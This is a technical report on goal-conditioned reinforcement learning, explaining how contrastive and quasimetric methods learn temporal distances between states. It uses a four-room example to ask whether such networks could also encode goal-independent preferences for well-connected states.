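# Learned temporal distances in goal-reaching agents, and whether they encode centrality or control independent of the goal

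## Goal-reaching agents and the distance between any two states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. In the standard problem, a single reward function defines a single task. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also takes a goal as input, usually a state of the world to bring about, and the same trained network must work for any goal it is given. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Kaelbling, and researchers have since studied it largely in robotics.

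A goal-reaching agent has to know how to get from any state to any other. Several training methods meet that need by learning a kind of distance, which measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. The result is like a very large table with an entry for each pair of states, though in practice a neural network computes each entry on request. Distances between pairs can also reveal something about individual states, just as a railway timetable can show which stations are hubs. The rest of this report is about whether a network that learns these distances also learns something like which states are hubs, and whether that could influence the agent whatever its goal.

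### States, actions and values

The example throughout is an agent moving between four rooms, A, B, C and D. Two-way doors join A to B and B to C. A one-way door leads from C to D, and another from D back to A. At each step the agent walks through one door.

A state is a full description of the agent's situation, here the room it is in. An action is one of the choices open to it, here a door. A policy π assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. The value function V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. In both totals, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, interprets the discount as a probability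 of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step.

Discounting is one common way to make the value function reflect distance to the goal. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 on arriving at its goal and nothing before that. With γ = 0.99, arriving after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving after 17 steps is worth 0.84. Murphy gives the example of a short corridor with the reward at one end. If γ = 1, both directions are equally valuable to an agent in the middle, since it can still reach the reward eventually either way. At γ = 0.9, the direction of the shortest path has the higher value. The other common way is to give the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives, without discounting. The value of a state is then the negative of the expected number of steps to the goal.

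A goal-conditioned agent has a policy π(a | s, g) that takes both the current state s and a goal g. The commanded goal is the one the agent receives for the current episode. In room C, the agent should take the one-way door if its commanded goal is D and turn back if it is B.

Early in training, such an agent seldom reaches its commanded goal, so hindsight relabeling (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) replaces that goal in the stored data with a state the agent reached later in the same run. A failed attempt to reach D that ended in A becomes a successful demonstration of how to reach A. Murphy describes the version that always uses the run's final state, while *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) describes the broader practice of using future states from anywhere in the run.

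### Discounted occupancy

Once later states can stand in as goals, it becomes useful to know which states an agent is likely to be in later, and how soon. The discounted occupancy of a state g, for an agent that starts in s and follows policy π, is

$$p^{\pi}_{\gamma}(g \mid s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P^{\pi}(s_t = g \mid s_0 = s)$$

where the last factor is the probability that the agent is in g after exactly t steps. The factor 1 − γ in front makes the occupancies of all the states add up to 1. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the recipe for drawing a sample from this distribution: draw a number of steps from a geometric distribution, run the policy for that many steps, and record the state. Drawing from a geometric distribution amounts to tossing a biased coin before each step and stopping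 the first time it comes up "end", which happens with probability 1 − γ.

Suppose an agent walks repeatedly around the loop A, B, C, D, with γ set to 0.5 to keep the fractions simple. If it starts in A, the occupancies of A, B, C and D are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, halving with each step from A. Occupancy therefore encodes distance on a logarithmic scale. For example, D's occupancy is one eighth of A's, or 0.5 to the power 3, and D is three steps from A.

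Eysenbach and colleagues define the reward at each step as (1 − γ) times the probability that the goal is the next state. They prove that the Q-function for this reward equals the discounted occupancy of the goal, conditional on the current state and action. Any method for estimating the probability of a future state can therefore also estimate the Q-function, including contrastive training, which trains a model to distinguish real future states from random ones.

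### Temporal distance, and under which policy

A temporal distance measures how long it takes to get from one state to another, usually as the expected number of steps. In *Learning Temporal Distances*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list other definitions that seem reasonable at first, such as the probability of being at the goal at a particular time or of ever reaching it. They hold that all the definitions coincide with the smallest number of steps in a deterministic world, where an action always has the same result. This seems not quite right for the probability of ever reaching the goal, which is 1 for every pair of states in the four rooms under a sensible policy. Chance complicates matters enough to need separate treatment, but the four rooms contain none, because a door always leads to the same place.

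*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes temporal distances by the policy they reflect. The behavioral distance is the temporal distance under the policy that collected the data, while the optimal distance is the temporal distance under the best policy for reaching a particular goal.

The average number of steps an agent takes between two states can be much larger than the smallest number possible. Suppose the data come from an agent that picks a door at random in every room, and let h be the average number of steps it needs to reach D. A's only door leads to B, so h(A) = 1 + h(B). From B the agent goes to A or C with equal chance, so h(B) = 1 + ½h(A) + ½h(C). From C it either enters D or turns back to B, so h(C) = 1 + ½h(B). Solving these equations gives 9 steps from A, 8 from B and 5 from C, while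 the shortest routes take 3, 2 and 1. The distortion is also uneven. The same method gives an average of 2 steps from C to B. Measured this way, D is more than twice as far from C as B is, although both rooms are next to C.

Learning methods tend to estimate either the behavioral distance or the optimal one. Monte Carlo methods learn directly from which states followed which in the recorded runs, and they often estimate the behavioral distance. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that contrastive learning, one such method, recovers the behavioral distance rather than the optimal one. Methods based on Q-learning, which update each estimate from the best estimate at the next step, typically aim at the optimal distance, but their errors compound over long journeys. A recorded run by itself gives only an upper bound on the optimal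 distance. If a run went from one state to another in ten steps, the shortest route takes ten steps or fewer. As *Progress-JEPA* (2026) points out, the run's length equals the optimal distance only when the run followed a shortest path.

The results so far do not quite show that the optimal distance is the better one to learn. Myers and colleagues observe in their 2025 paper that Monte Carlo methods often outperform their Q-learning counterparts, even though only Q-learning aims at the optimal distance. They consider it unclear which hurts performance more, learning the wrong distance fairly well or learning the right one with accumulated errors.

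### The table for the four rooms

These are the optimal distances in the four rooms, with the starting room on the left and the goal along the top.

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

No single fixed route produces this table. An agent in B must take one door to reach A in one step and the other door to reach C in one step, so the row for B alone requires a policy that depends on the goal.

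The table is not symmetric. Going from C to D takes one step, but coming back takes three because the agent has to go through A and B. Going from A to D takes three steps and coming back takes one. Asymmetry like that of a one-way door is common in physical systems. Myers and colleagues use the example of a mountain, which is harder to climb than to slide down.

The table does obey the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third room is never shorter than the distance itself. The distance from A to D is 3, and going through C takes 2 + 1, which is the same because C lies on the way. The distance from D to B is 2, but going through C takes 3 + 1 = 4. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) explain in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that the plans that pass through a waypoint are only some of the plans for reaching the goal, so the best of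 them cannot be better than the best plan overall. A distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the two directions is called a quasimetric, and some methods use networks that can represent only quasimetrics. If one state cannot be reached from another, the distance is infinite by convention. That never happens here, because the loop connects every room to every other.

The literature looks inconsistent on whether behavioral distances also obey the triangle inequality. Wang and colleagues state that the values of a policy that is not optimal may violate it, while Myers and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, say it holds for any temporal distance, including those that Monte Carlo methods learn. Both claims can be right if they refer to different policies. The inequality holds for an agent that ignores goals, like the random walker, because walking until it has visited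 C and then until it finds D is one way of getting to D. But a goal-conditioned agent can be good at some goals and bad at others. Suppose an agent goes straight to C on command but, when the goal is D, picks a door at random in B and takes the right door in C. It needs one step from B to C and one from C to D, but an average of four from B to D, which is twice the sum of the other two distances.

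### From pairs of rooms to single rooms

Each entry in the table is for a starting room and a goal, so no entry describes B alone. A goal-independent property is a property of a state or an action that stays the same whatever the commanded goal. Extracting one from the table requires a further operation, and more than one operation is possible.

Averaging along a row gives outgoing closeness, or how near a room is, on average, to the rooms an agent can reach from it. A taxi driver wants this from a place to wait for the next fare. Averaging down a column gives incoming closeness, or how near a room is, on average, for an agent that starts elsewhere. This is closer to what one would want from a hospital. If every door were two-way, the table would be symmetric and the two averages would be equal.

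The remaining candidate is control through actions. An agent in C can choose between two doors, and its choice determines where it will be next, while an agent in D has only one door. Empowerment, a quantity from information theory, measures how much an agent's actions can determine its future states. Control is somewhat related to closeness, since a room with more exits often has shorter routes out of it, but a room could be near everything and still give the agent no control over where it goes.

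Showing that one of these properties exists in some sense does not establish that the agent cares about it. There are at least three separate claims to distinguish. The weakest is that the property can be computed from the map. For the four rooms this takes only arithmetic, and it would be equally true of a table printed on paper. A stronger claim is that the network represents the property, meaning that a simple readout can recover it from the network's internal vectors. The strongest is that the network's behavior depends on the property, so that changing the internal quantity while leaving everything else alone would change which door the agent takes. Either of the first two claims can be true without the next one being true.

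Much of the work in this area assumes that a representation that captures reachability more accurately will improve control. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) objects that earlier comparisons changed both the learning procedure and the representation, which makes it hard to tell whether the information in the representation caused the difference in performance. The link from representation to behavior is therefore uncertain even for the distances, which these networks are trained to learn. It should be treated with at least as much caution for closeness, which is only a by-product of that training.

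The question is still worth pursuing because a preference shared across all goals would not show up in the goal the agent was given. Suppose an agent in C is commanded to reach A, and can go through either B or D in two steps. An agent with a slight preference for well-connected rooms would go through B every time. It would reach A as fast as possible and have a perfect success rate, but nobody could predict its route from the commanded goal alone. If the commanded goal were D instead, it would still go straight through the one-way door. The preference would be detectable only if someone looked for a common pattern in the agent's choices across many goals, or if it grew strong enough to make the agent take extra steps.

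## How contrastive reinforcement learning estimates reachability

Whether an agent can have such a preference depends on what its network learns to compute and how much training leaves undetermined. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues presented in 2022, trains a network to score real future states differently from random ones. The scores that best separate the two measure reachability, although the method never computes a distance directly.

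### Real futures and random ones

The agent keeps its past runs in a store called the replay buffer. Each round of training then goes as follows.

1. Draw a state s from the buffer, along with the action a that the agent took there.
2. Draw a later state from the same run, a geometrically distributed number of steps ahead. This is the positive example.
3. Look up later states for other, randomly chosen states and actions. These are the negative examples.
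4. Feed s and a to an encoder, a network that turns its input into a vector, and feed each candidate future state g to another encoder. The inner product of the two vectors is the score of the pair.
5. Adjust both encoders so that the positive example scores higher and the negative examples score lower.
6. Adjust the policy so that, for any given goal, it picks actions with high scores.

The function that produces the scores is the critic, f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g), where φ and ψ are the two encoders. For one positive example g⁺ and one negative example g⁻, training maximizes

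$$\log \sigma\big(f(s,a,g^{+})\big) + \log\big(1-\sigma(f(s,a,g^{-}))\big)$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a score into a probability that the pair is real. This is the binary loss, because the critic classifies each pair on its own as real or random.

Each batch contains 256 state-action pairs, each matched with a future state. Because the encoders are separate, scoring every combination takes little more computation than scoring only the matched ones, so each batch supplies 256 positive examples and 65,280 negative ones. Training requires no rewards or labeled distances between states.

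### What the scores converge to

Take a single state-action pair and a single candidate g. It turns up as a positive example with probability p(g | s, a), which is the discounted occupancy of g after the agent takes action a in s. It turns up as a negative example with probability p(g), which is how common g is among later states in the data as a whole. The expected objective for this combination is

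$$p(g\mid s,a)\,\log\sigma(f) + p(g)\,\log(1-\sigma(f))$$

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p(g | s, a)(1 − σ(f)) = p(g)σ(f). Since σ(f)/(1 − σ(f)) equals e to the power f, the best possible score is

$$f^{*}(s,a,g) = \log p(g\mid s,a) - \log p(g)$$

A score of 0 means that taking a in s makes g no more and no less likely than usual. (Counting all 255 mismatches per row as negatives lowers every score by log 255, but that changes no comparison. Eysenbach and colleagues tried giving positives and negatives equal total weight and saw no effect on performance.)

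The four rooms show the effect of dividing by p(g). An agent that picks doors at random spends 30% of its time in A, 40% in B, 20% in C and 10% in D. For each of the agent's two choices in C, the table gives the resulting occupancies with γ = 0.5 and their ratios p(g | s, a)/p(g). The critic's score is the logarithm of this ratio.

| Goal | p(g) | Occupancy, door to B | Occupancy, door to D | Ratio, door to B | Ratio, door to D |
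|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 2.89 | 2.60 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.55 |

After taking the door to D, the agent is about twice as likely to be in C as in D at the random stopping time, because it starts in C. The two ratios are still nearly equal, because the agent is in C twice as often overall. Dividing by p(g) makes rare states look closer than common ones.

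Dividing by p(g) does not affect the choice of action. For any one goal, p(g) is the same for both doors, so the door with the higher occupancy also has the higher score. But p(g) can differ between goals, so one cannot read the scores for different goals as distances on a common scale without a correction, such as the successor distance discussed with stochastic environments.

In the row for A, the door from C to D scores much higher than the door from C to B, even though both can lead to A in two steps. An agent that goes through D must continue to A, while one that goes through B and picks doors at random returns to C half of the time. The critic's scores therefore reflect the behavioral distance, which depends on how the agent that collected the data chose its doors.

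### The critic describes an average over commanded goals

In practice the data come from a goal-conditioned agent, which behaves differently for each commanded goal. One might expect the critic's score for D to describe how the agent behaves when its commanded goal is D. It does not, and this is easy to miss. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the exponential of the optimal score equals a Q-function divided by p(g), and they then remark that the Q-function belongs to the policy averaged over all commanded goals. The positive examples come from every run that passed through s and took action a, whatever the agent was trying to reach. Written out, the occupancy in the critic is

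$$p(g\mid s,a) = \sum_{g'} P(\text{commanded goal is } g' \mid s,a)\; p^{\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,\,g')}(g\mid s,a)$$

Suppose half of the recorded visits to A come from episodes with D as the commanded goal and half from episodes with B. When the goal is D, the agent goes straight there through B and C. When the goal is B, the agent goes to B and then moves back and forth between A and B to stay close, so it never reaches D. The critic's occupancy of D from A is then half of what it would be for an agent heading to D, which lowers the score by log 2, or about 0.69. With γ = 0.99, each additional step to a goal lowers the log occupancy by only about 0.01, so the halving lowers the score as much as about 69 extra steps would.

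The distortion is harmless in A, which has only one door, but in C it could determine which door the agent takes. Every run that enters D continues to A, while some runs that enter B were commanded to go there and may turn back towards C. So even if the agent takes a shortest route to every goal, the critic can score one of two equally short routes to A higher because of the agent's behavior when it has a different goal.

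Eysenbach and colleagues also describe the average as a single policy that picks each action with its mean probability across goals. This description seems right for how often the agent visits each state overall, but not always for where it goes from a particular state. The agent keeps its commanded goal for the whole episode, whereas the averaged policy in effect draws a new goal at every step.

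In theory, filtering the training data closes the gap. The filter discards any stretch of a run whose actions would have had a noticeably different probability if the state it reached had been the commanded goal. If the ratio of the two probabilities may differ from 1 by at most ε, one round of training lowers the expected return for any goal by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), assuming a finite table of states and actions and an optimal critic. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 198ε. The return here is a probability, so the bound is only informative if ε is below about 0.005, which makes the filter very strict. In the paper's experiments, the filter sometimes hurt performance, and the main results don't use it, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm people actually use.

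C-learning, an older related method, avoids the averaging by updating each score partly from the score at the next step, using the action that the policy would choose there for the goal in question. It therefore estimates the probability that the agent reaches g when g is its commanded goal. However, the method is more complicated and relies on its own estimates. In the 2022 comparisons, neither method outperformed the other throughout, and a simple sum of the two losses gave the most consistently good results.

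### What each loss leaves undetermined

The binary loss determines the score of every pair. Adding 1 to all the scores for some action would change the probabilities σ(f) and make the loss worse. Most recent work uses another family of losses, usually called InfoNCE, which don't fully determine the scores.

They rely on the softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In the forward version, the critic has to identify the true future state of a given state-action pair among all the future states in the batch:

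$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}$$

Adding any function c(s, a) to the critic multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. The loss is therefore the same for every choice of c, and the best critic is log p(g | s, a) − log p(g) + c(s, a). The function c is called a goal-independent term because it does not change with the commanded goal. It raises or lowers an action's score by the same amount for every goal, so it can change which action the agent takes, as a later section explains.

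The backward version fixes a goal and trains the critic to identify the state-action pair that led to it. Adding any function d(g) to the critic leaves this loss unchanged, and it doesn't affect the choice of action because d(g) is the same for every action. The symmetrized loss is the sum of the forward and backward losses, so its best critic must have both the form log p(g | s, a) − log p(g) + c(s, a) and the form log p(g | s, a) − log p(g) + d(g). This requires c(s, a) = d(g) for every state-action pair and goal, which is possible only if both functions are the same constant.

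| Loss | What training compares | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | each pair on its own, real or random | nothing |
| Forward softmax | candidate goals for one state and action | any function c(s, a) |
| Backward softmax | candidate states and actions for one goal | any function d(g) |
| Symmetrized softmax | both of these | a single constant |

All of this assumes a perfect critic and unlimited data. A real network has some value of c(s, a) whichever loss it uses. The forward loss does not constrain that value, so it depends on factors such as the initial weights and the architecture, and it could be large or close to zero everywhere.

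Eysenbach and colleagues noticed the problem when they derived the forward version in an appendix. Their remedy is to penalize the square of the log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. For an optimal critic with an extra term c(s, a), and N random goals in the batch, it works out as

$$\log \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{p(g_j\mid s,a)}{p(g_j)}\,e^{c(s,a)} \;\approx\; \log N + c(s,a)$$

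because the ratio averages 1 over random goals. The penalty is smallest when c(s, a) = −log N for every state and action. Their own derivation replaces the sum with an average and arrives at 0 instead, but the difference does not matter for behavior. What counts is that the penalty pushes the term towards the same value for every action. They gave it a weight of 0.01, so the push is gentle.

Later work kept the penalty after moving on from the version it was made for. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, released JaxGCRL, a codebase that much of the later work builds on. Its standard settings combine the symmetrized loss with a log-sum-exp penalty of weight 0.1. They call the penalty essential, citing the 2022 paper for the claim that InfoNCE deteriorates badly without it. This is a little surprising,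 since the symmetrized loss leaves no action term free. Perhaps the penalty also helps by limiting the overall size of the scores. If so, its usefulness is not evidence that a free action term was causing harm.

*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) uses the backward loss, which already fixes the action term, but still keeps the penalty. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) uses a binary loss that learns from the next step, as C-learning does, so it has no free term to penalize. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives its loss as the forward version, which leaves the action term free, and its experiments use the JaxGCRL codebase.

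Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared ten losses on simulated robots. The binary loss, which fully determines the score, was among the weakest, while the variants of InfoNCE performed about equally well. One of the better losses borrows its form from preference training for language models. It depends only on differences between the scores of goals for the same state and action, so it leaves c(s, a) free, as the forward softmax does. Its success rates were among the highest, though its agents tended to stay at the goal for less time. Every loss in the comparison was combined with the log-sum-exp penalty, which constrains c(s, a), so we cannot tell from these results how any of them would perform without the penalty.

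### From shallow networks to deep ones

The 2022 results are now mainly of historical interest. The hardest task was to pick up a block with a robot arm and move it to another bin. Contrastive training was the only method compared that solved this task from numerical state readings. It succeeded less than half the time from camera images, though the other methods made no progress. The encoders had two hidden layers of 256 units.

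Zheng and colleagues adapted the method to robot images and fixed datasets, and found that seemingly minor choices had large effects. On a simulated drawer task, starting the last layer of each encoder with weights no larger than 10⁻¹², instead of in a more usual range, raised the success rate from 33% to 82%. The tiny weights make all the vectors almost identical at the start of training. A small image network reached 81%, while a much larger one reached 28%, apparently because the larger one overfitted. With these and a few other changes, the method worked on a real robot arm.

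Bortkiewicz and colleagues then made training up to 22 times faster by running both the simulator and the training on a single graphics processor, so that ten million steps take about ten minutes. They also replaced the inner product with the negative Euclidean distance between the two vectors, f = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖, which kept agents near their goals for longer. (The main text of their paper omits the minus sign, but the appendix includes it.) The inner product still did best at pushing a ball to a target when they trained for 300 million steps.

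In 2022, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the policy should practice on goals drawn at random from the buffer. Practicing only on states from later in the same run worked poorly, perhaps because those goals are too easy. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also reversed this choice, and got better results by using those later states. Nobody seems to have explained the disagreement, so findings from one version of the method may not carry over to another.

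The largest improvement came from making the networks deeper. Networks in this field usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues (2025) compared networks of 4 layers with networks of up to 64. Performance, measured as time spent near the goal, rose by a factor of 2 to 5 in robotic manipulation, more than 20 in long mazes, and more than 50 for a simulated humanoid. The deeper networks outperformed all the other goal-reaching methods on 8 of 10 tasks. In a U-shaped humanoid maze, performance was still improving with 1,024 layers in the encoders.

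Performance often improved abruptly at a particular network depth, which was 8 layers in one maze and 64 in a humanoid maze. With 4-layer networks, a humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal. With 16 layers it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in its way.

Depth seems to affect how well the critic captures distance. Wang and colleagues plotted the critic's scores in a maze where the agent first has to move away from its goal. The 4-layer critic gave high scores to places near the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer critic's scores followed the corridors. The theory above shows that the optimal critic describes reachability, but these plots suggest that a shallow network may fall well short of that optimum. They cover only one maze and are not a quantitative measurement.

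A more controlled experiment tested whether deep networks do better because they learn more from the same data or because they collect better data. One agent collected all the experience, and a deep and a shallow network both learned from it without acting. The deep learner did clearly better when the collecting agent was deep, but both learners did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helps in both ways, but it cannot make up for parts of the world missing from the data. This may be related to the paper's finding that extra depth brought little or no benefit on fixed datasets.

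Agents with deep networks also showed some stitching, combining pieces of different runs into a route that no run contained. In one maze, the agent trained only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart and was tested on goals 4 to 6 units away. With 4 layers it reached only the nearest test goals, while with 64 layers it sometimes reached the farthest. The derivation of the optimal critic does not predict this, because that critic depends only on what the agents in the data went on to do.

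### Scoring several actions at once

The newest change, introduced in *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, August 2026), is to have the critic score a sequence of actions, usually three, instead of a single one. The positive examples are the same as before. The policy outputs three actions and by default carries out all of them before observing the state again. Across 11 online environments, success rates rose by 93.1% and time at the goal by 111.2%. On 18 fixed datasets of robotic manipulation, success rose by 31.7%.

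These are relative gains, and nearly all of the improvement on the manipulation datasets comes from the half with noisy actions. On that half, the unweighted average of the published success rates rises from 18% to 29%. On the other half, which contains fairly purposeful behavior, it rises from about 30% to 31%. Results also vary by task. Success rose from 1% to 42% on one noisy puzzle but fell from 12% to 5% on a three-cube task with purposeful data. With four cubes, neither version ever succeeded.

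Korniak and colleagues explain this through the information that actions carry about the future. The critic can distinguish two actions only if they lead to different futures. In room C they do, since one door makes D 13 times as likely as the other does. A single noisy twitch of a robot arm hardly changes where the arm will be a hundred steps later, so different actions get nearly the same score and the policy has little basis for choosing between them. Three actions together carry more information about the future. The same reasoning suggests that when the scores of single actions are this close, even a small goal-independent term could decide between them, though Korniak and colleagues did not look for one.

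Plain contrastive learning, with single actions and networks of ordinary depth, is still far from reliable. Swaminathan and colleagues used it as a baseline on nine navigation and pushing tasks, counting an episode as a success if the agent entered the goal region even once. Success rates ranged from 0% in a humanoid maze to 46% on a task where a four-legged robot must push a block out of its way. Their variant keeps the same critic loss but gives the policy the direction and distance to its target, measured in the critic's vectors, instead of the target's raw coordinates. It also collects experience by directing the agent through intermediate targets. The variant did better than the baseline on seven of the nine tasks, and raised success on the easiest pushing task from 4% to 55%.

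## How quasimetric learning recovers shortest distances

A contrastive critic's scores depend on how the agents in the data behaved. Quasimetric learning instead aims to recover the optimal distance, which depends only on the environment. It restricts the network to functions that obey the triangle inequality, and this restriction contributes more than one might expect to recovering that distance.

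### Optimal costs and quasimetrics are the same functions

Suppose every transition has a length, which is 1 for each door in the four rooms. Let d\*(s, g) be the length of the shortest route from s to g. Like numbers of steps, these distances obey the triangle inequality, d\*(s, g) ≤ d\*(s, w) + d\*(w, g), because the shortest route through a state w is one of the possible routes from s to g.

An agent already at its goal has no distance left to cover, so d\*(s, s) = 0, which is the other requirement for a quasimetric. When outcomes are random, the same argument works for expected distances.

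Wang and colleagues proved the converse in 2023, showing that every quasimetric d is the optimal cost of some decision problem. Their construction gives the agent one action for each state x, which takes it from its current state s straight to x at a cost of d(s, x). The triangle inequality ensures that no detour has a lower total cost than the direct move. With a single fixed goal, the optimal values can be any function of the state, so they have no such structure.

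Every quasimetric gives the shortest distances in some possible environment, whether that environment has one obvious hub or none. A network that can represent only quasimetrics therefore still has to learn from data which states, if any, are hubs.

Behavioral distances are not always quasimetrics, as we saw with the agent that picked doors at random in B only when its goal was D. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the triangle inequality fails by an infinite amount because the agent covers each of two legs in one step but never completes the whole journey when its goal is the far end.

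This makes it awkward to combine a quasimetric network with standard training. Q-learning and similar methods approach the optimal values through intermediate estimates. These estimates may be the values of imperfect policies, and the network cannot represent those values. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an objective whose solution is the optimal distance and that needs no intermediate values.

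### Pulling the chain taut

Their method is Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning, or QRL. They explain it with two objects joined by several chains. If someone pulls the objects apart, they stop when the shortest chain is taut, and the gap between them is then the length of that chain. In QRL the links are observed transitions, and training pulls on every pair of states at once:

$$\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\,[\,d(s,g)\,] \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,s') \le c(s,s') \;\text{ for every transition } s \to s'$$

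Here d can be any quasimetric, and c(s, s′) is the cost of the transition.

In the four rooms there are six transitions, so the constraints limit six distances to at most 1. For the journey from A to D, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(A,D) \le d(A,B) + d(B,C) + d(C,D) \le 1 + 1 + 1 = 3$$

No other route gives a tighter limit, so maximization pushes d(A, D) up to 3. A door leads straight from D to A, which holds d(D, A) at 1. The one-way doors produce this asymmetry without any separate instruction to learn it.

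Pushing one pair of rooms apart doesn't require pulling another pair together, because every entry in the table of optimal distances is at its upper limit simultaneously. The entries add up to 20, and any other permitted table has at least one smaller entry and so a smaller total. Training therefore recovers the optimal distances regardless of how often it draws each pair, as long as it draws every pair sometimes. Contrastive learning differs because its score depends on how common the goal is in the data.

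The exact-recovery theorem generalizes this argument. The optimal distance satisfies all the constraints, and no quasimetric that satisfies them can exceed it anywhere, so a function that maximizes the average must equal it for almost every pair that training can draw. The theorem assumes that

- the dynamics are deterministic,
- the search covers all quasimetrics,
- the constraint holds for every possible transition, and
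- the sampled states and goals cover the pairs of interest.

Covering the transitions matters as much as covering the pairs. If no run in the data went from C to D, nothing would limit d(A, D), and training would push it up indefinitely.

Under these assumptions, the solution can't include the kind of arbitrary goal-independent term that the forward softmax leaves free. Adding a positive amount to all the distances from B to other rooms would break the limits on B's doors, and subtracting an amount would lower the total. Any information about B alone in the solution is therefore determined by the map.

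In practice, the implementation only requires the average squared overshoot on transitions to stay below ε², with a multiplier that increases the penalty when the overshoot is too large. It also pulls pairs apart less strongly when they are already far apart, with about half the usual force at 500 steps. A second theorem covers a relaxed version in which the learned distance for each transition may exceed its cost by up to ε. The learned distance then approximates 1 + ε times the optimal one, and the probability that it falls short of that by more than δ is at most ε/δ times the average optimal distance. With ε = 0.25, as in the experiments, and an average optimal distance of, for example, 40 steps, the bound would be 10/δ. This is greater than 1 when δ is less than 10 steps, so it gives no information about shortfalls that small. The theorems are better at explaining why the method works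 than at predicting how accurate a particular network will be.

To choose actions, the agent also needs to know where each action leads. QRL trains a small model that takes the vector for the current state and an action, and predicts the vector for the next state. The value of an action is the distance from the predicted vector to the goal's vector, plus the length of the step. If the predicted and actual next states are within δ of each other in both directions, the triangle inequality limits the error added by the prediction to δ for every goal. The model can therefore learn the effects of actions from single steps and still be useful for distant goals.

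### The 2023 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested QRL on MountainCar, a standard problem where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. Gravity and momentum make many trips much harder in one direction than in the other. To compute the true distances, they divided position and velocity into a 160 by 160 grid of states. They collected about 200,000 transitions by taking random actions. The scores below are averages over all 25,600 starting states, scaled so that a planner that knows the full dynamics scores 100. All the methods in the table learned to reach many goals.

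| Method | Top of the hill | Nine other goals |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 96 | 86 |
| QRL's objective with a symmetric distance | 96 | 73 |
| Q-learning | 89 | 22 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 96 | 86 |
| Contrastive learning | 84 | 54 |
| Contrastive learning with a quasimetric network | 84 | 72 |
| MSG (a large ensemble of cautious Q-functions) | 14 | 38 |
| Diffuser (generates whole trajectories) | 20 | 36 |

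The architecture seems to explain most of QRL's advantage in control here, since Q-learning with a quasimetric network did just as well. QRL learned faster, though, and its plotted distances followed the true ones more closely. The contrastive values mostly resembled the distances for a random driver, as the theory predicts for random data. A planner that used only the recorded transitions scored 76 on the nine other goals, below QRL, so the network must have generalized usefully to unrecorded transitions.

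On fixed datasets from three simulated mazes, QRL averaged 163 for random goals and contrastive learning averaged 151, on a scale where a hand-written controller scores 100. The gap was much larger for a single fixed goal, where QRL averaged 142 and contrastive learning 62. Wang and colleagues point out that the agents that collected this data were not trying to reach that goal, so behavioral distances are a poor guide to it. QRL still did worse on the single-goal task in the smallest maze, scoring 72 against 95 for contrastive learning.

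When agents collected their own data with a simulated robot arm, QRL learned to push an object with about a fifth as much experience as contrastive learning needed. Quasimetric critics trained in the usual way, which had worked well on MountainCar, were among the worst methods on the robot tasks. With continuous actions, an agent has to learn a separate policy alongside the critic, and the critic must then represent that policy's values, which need not form a quasimetric.

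These three-year-old results showed that both the objective and the architecture matter. But the mazes were fairly easy, and QRL has since performed poorly in larger ones.

### Networks that can represent only quasimetrics

The usual design has an encoder, which maps each state to a vector, and a head, which is a formula that turns two vectors into a distance. If the head is a quasimetric on vectors, the whole network is a quasimetric on states, whatever the encoder has learned.

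Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Metric Residual Network (MRN), which adds a symmetric part and an asymmetric part:

$$d(x,y) = \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert_2 + \max_{i}\,\big(h_i(x)-h_i(y)\big)_+$$

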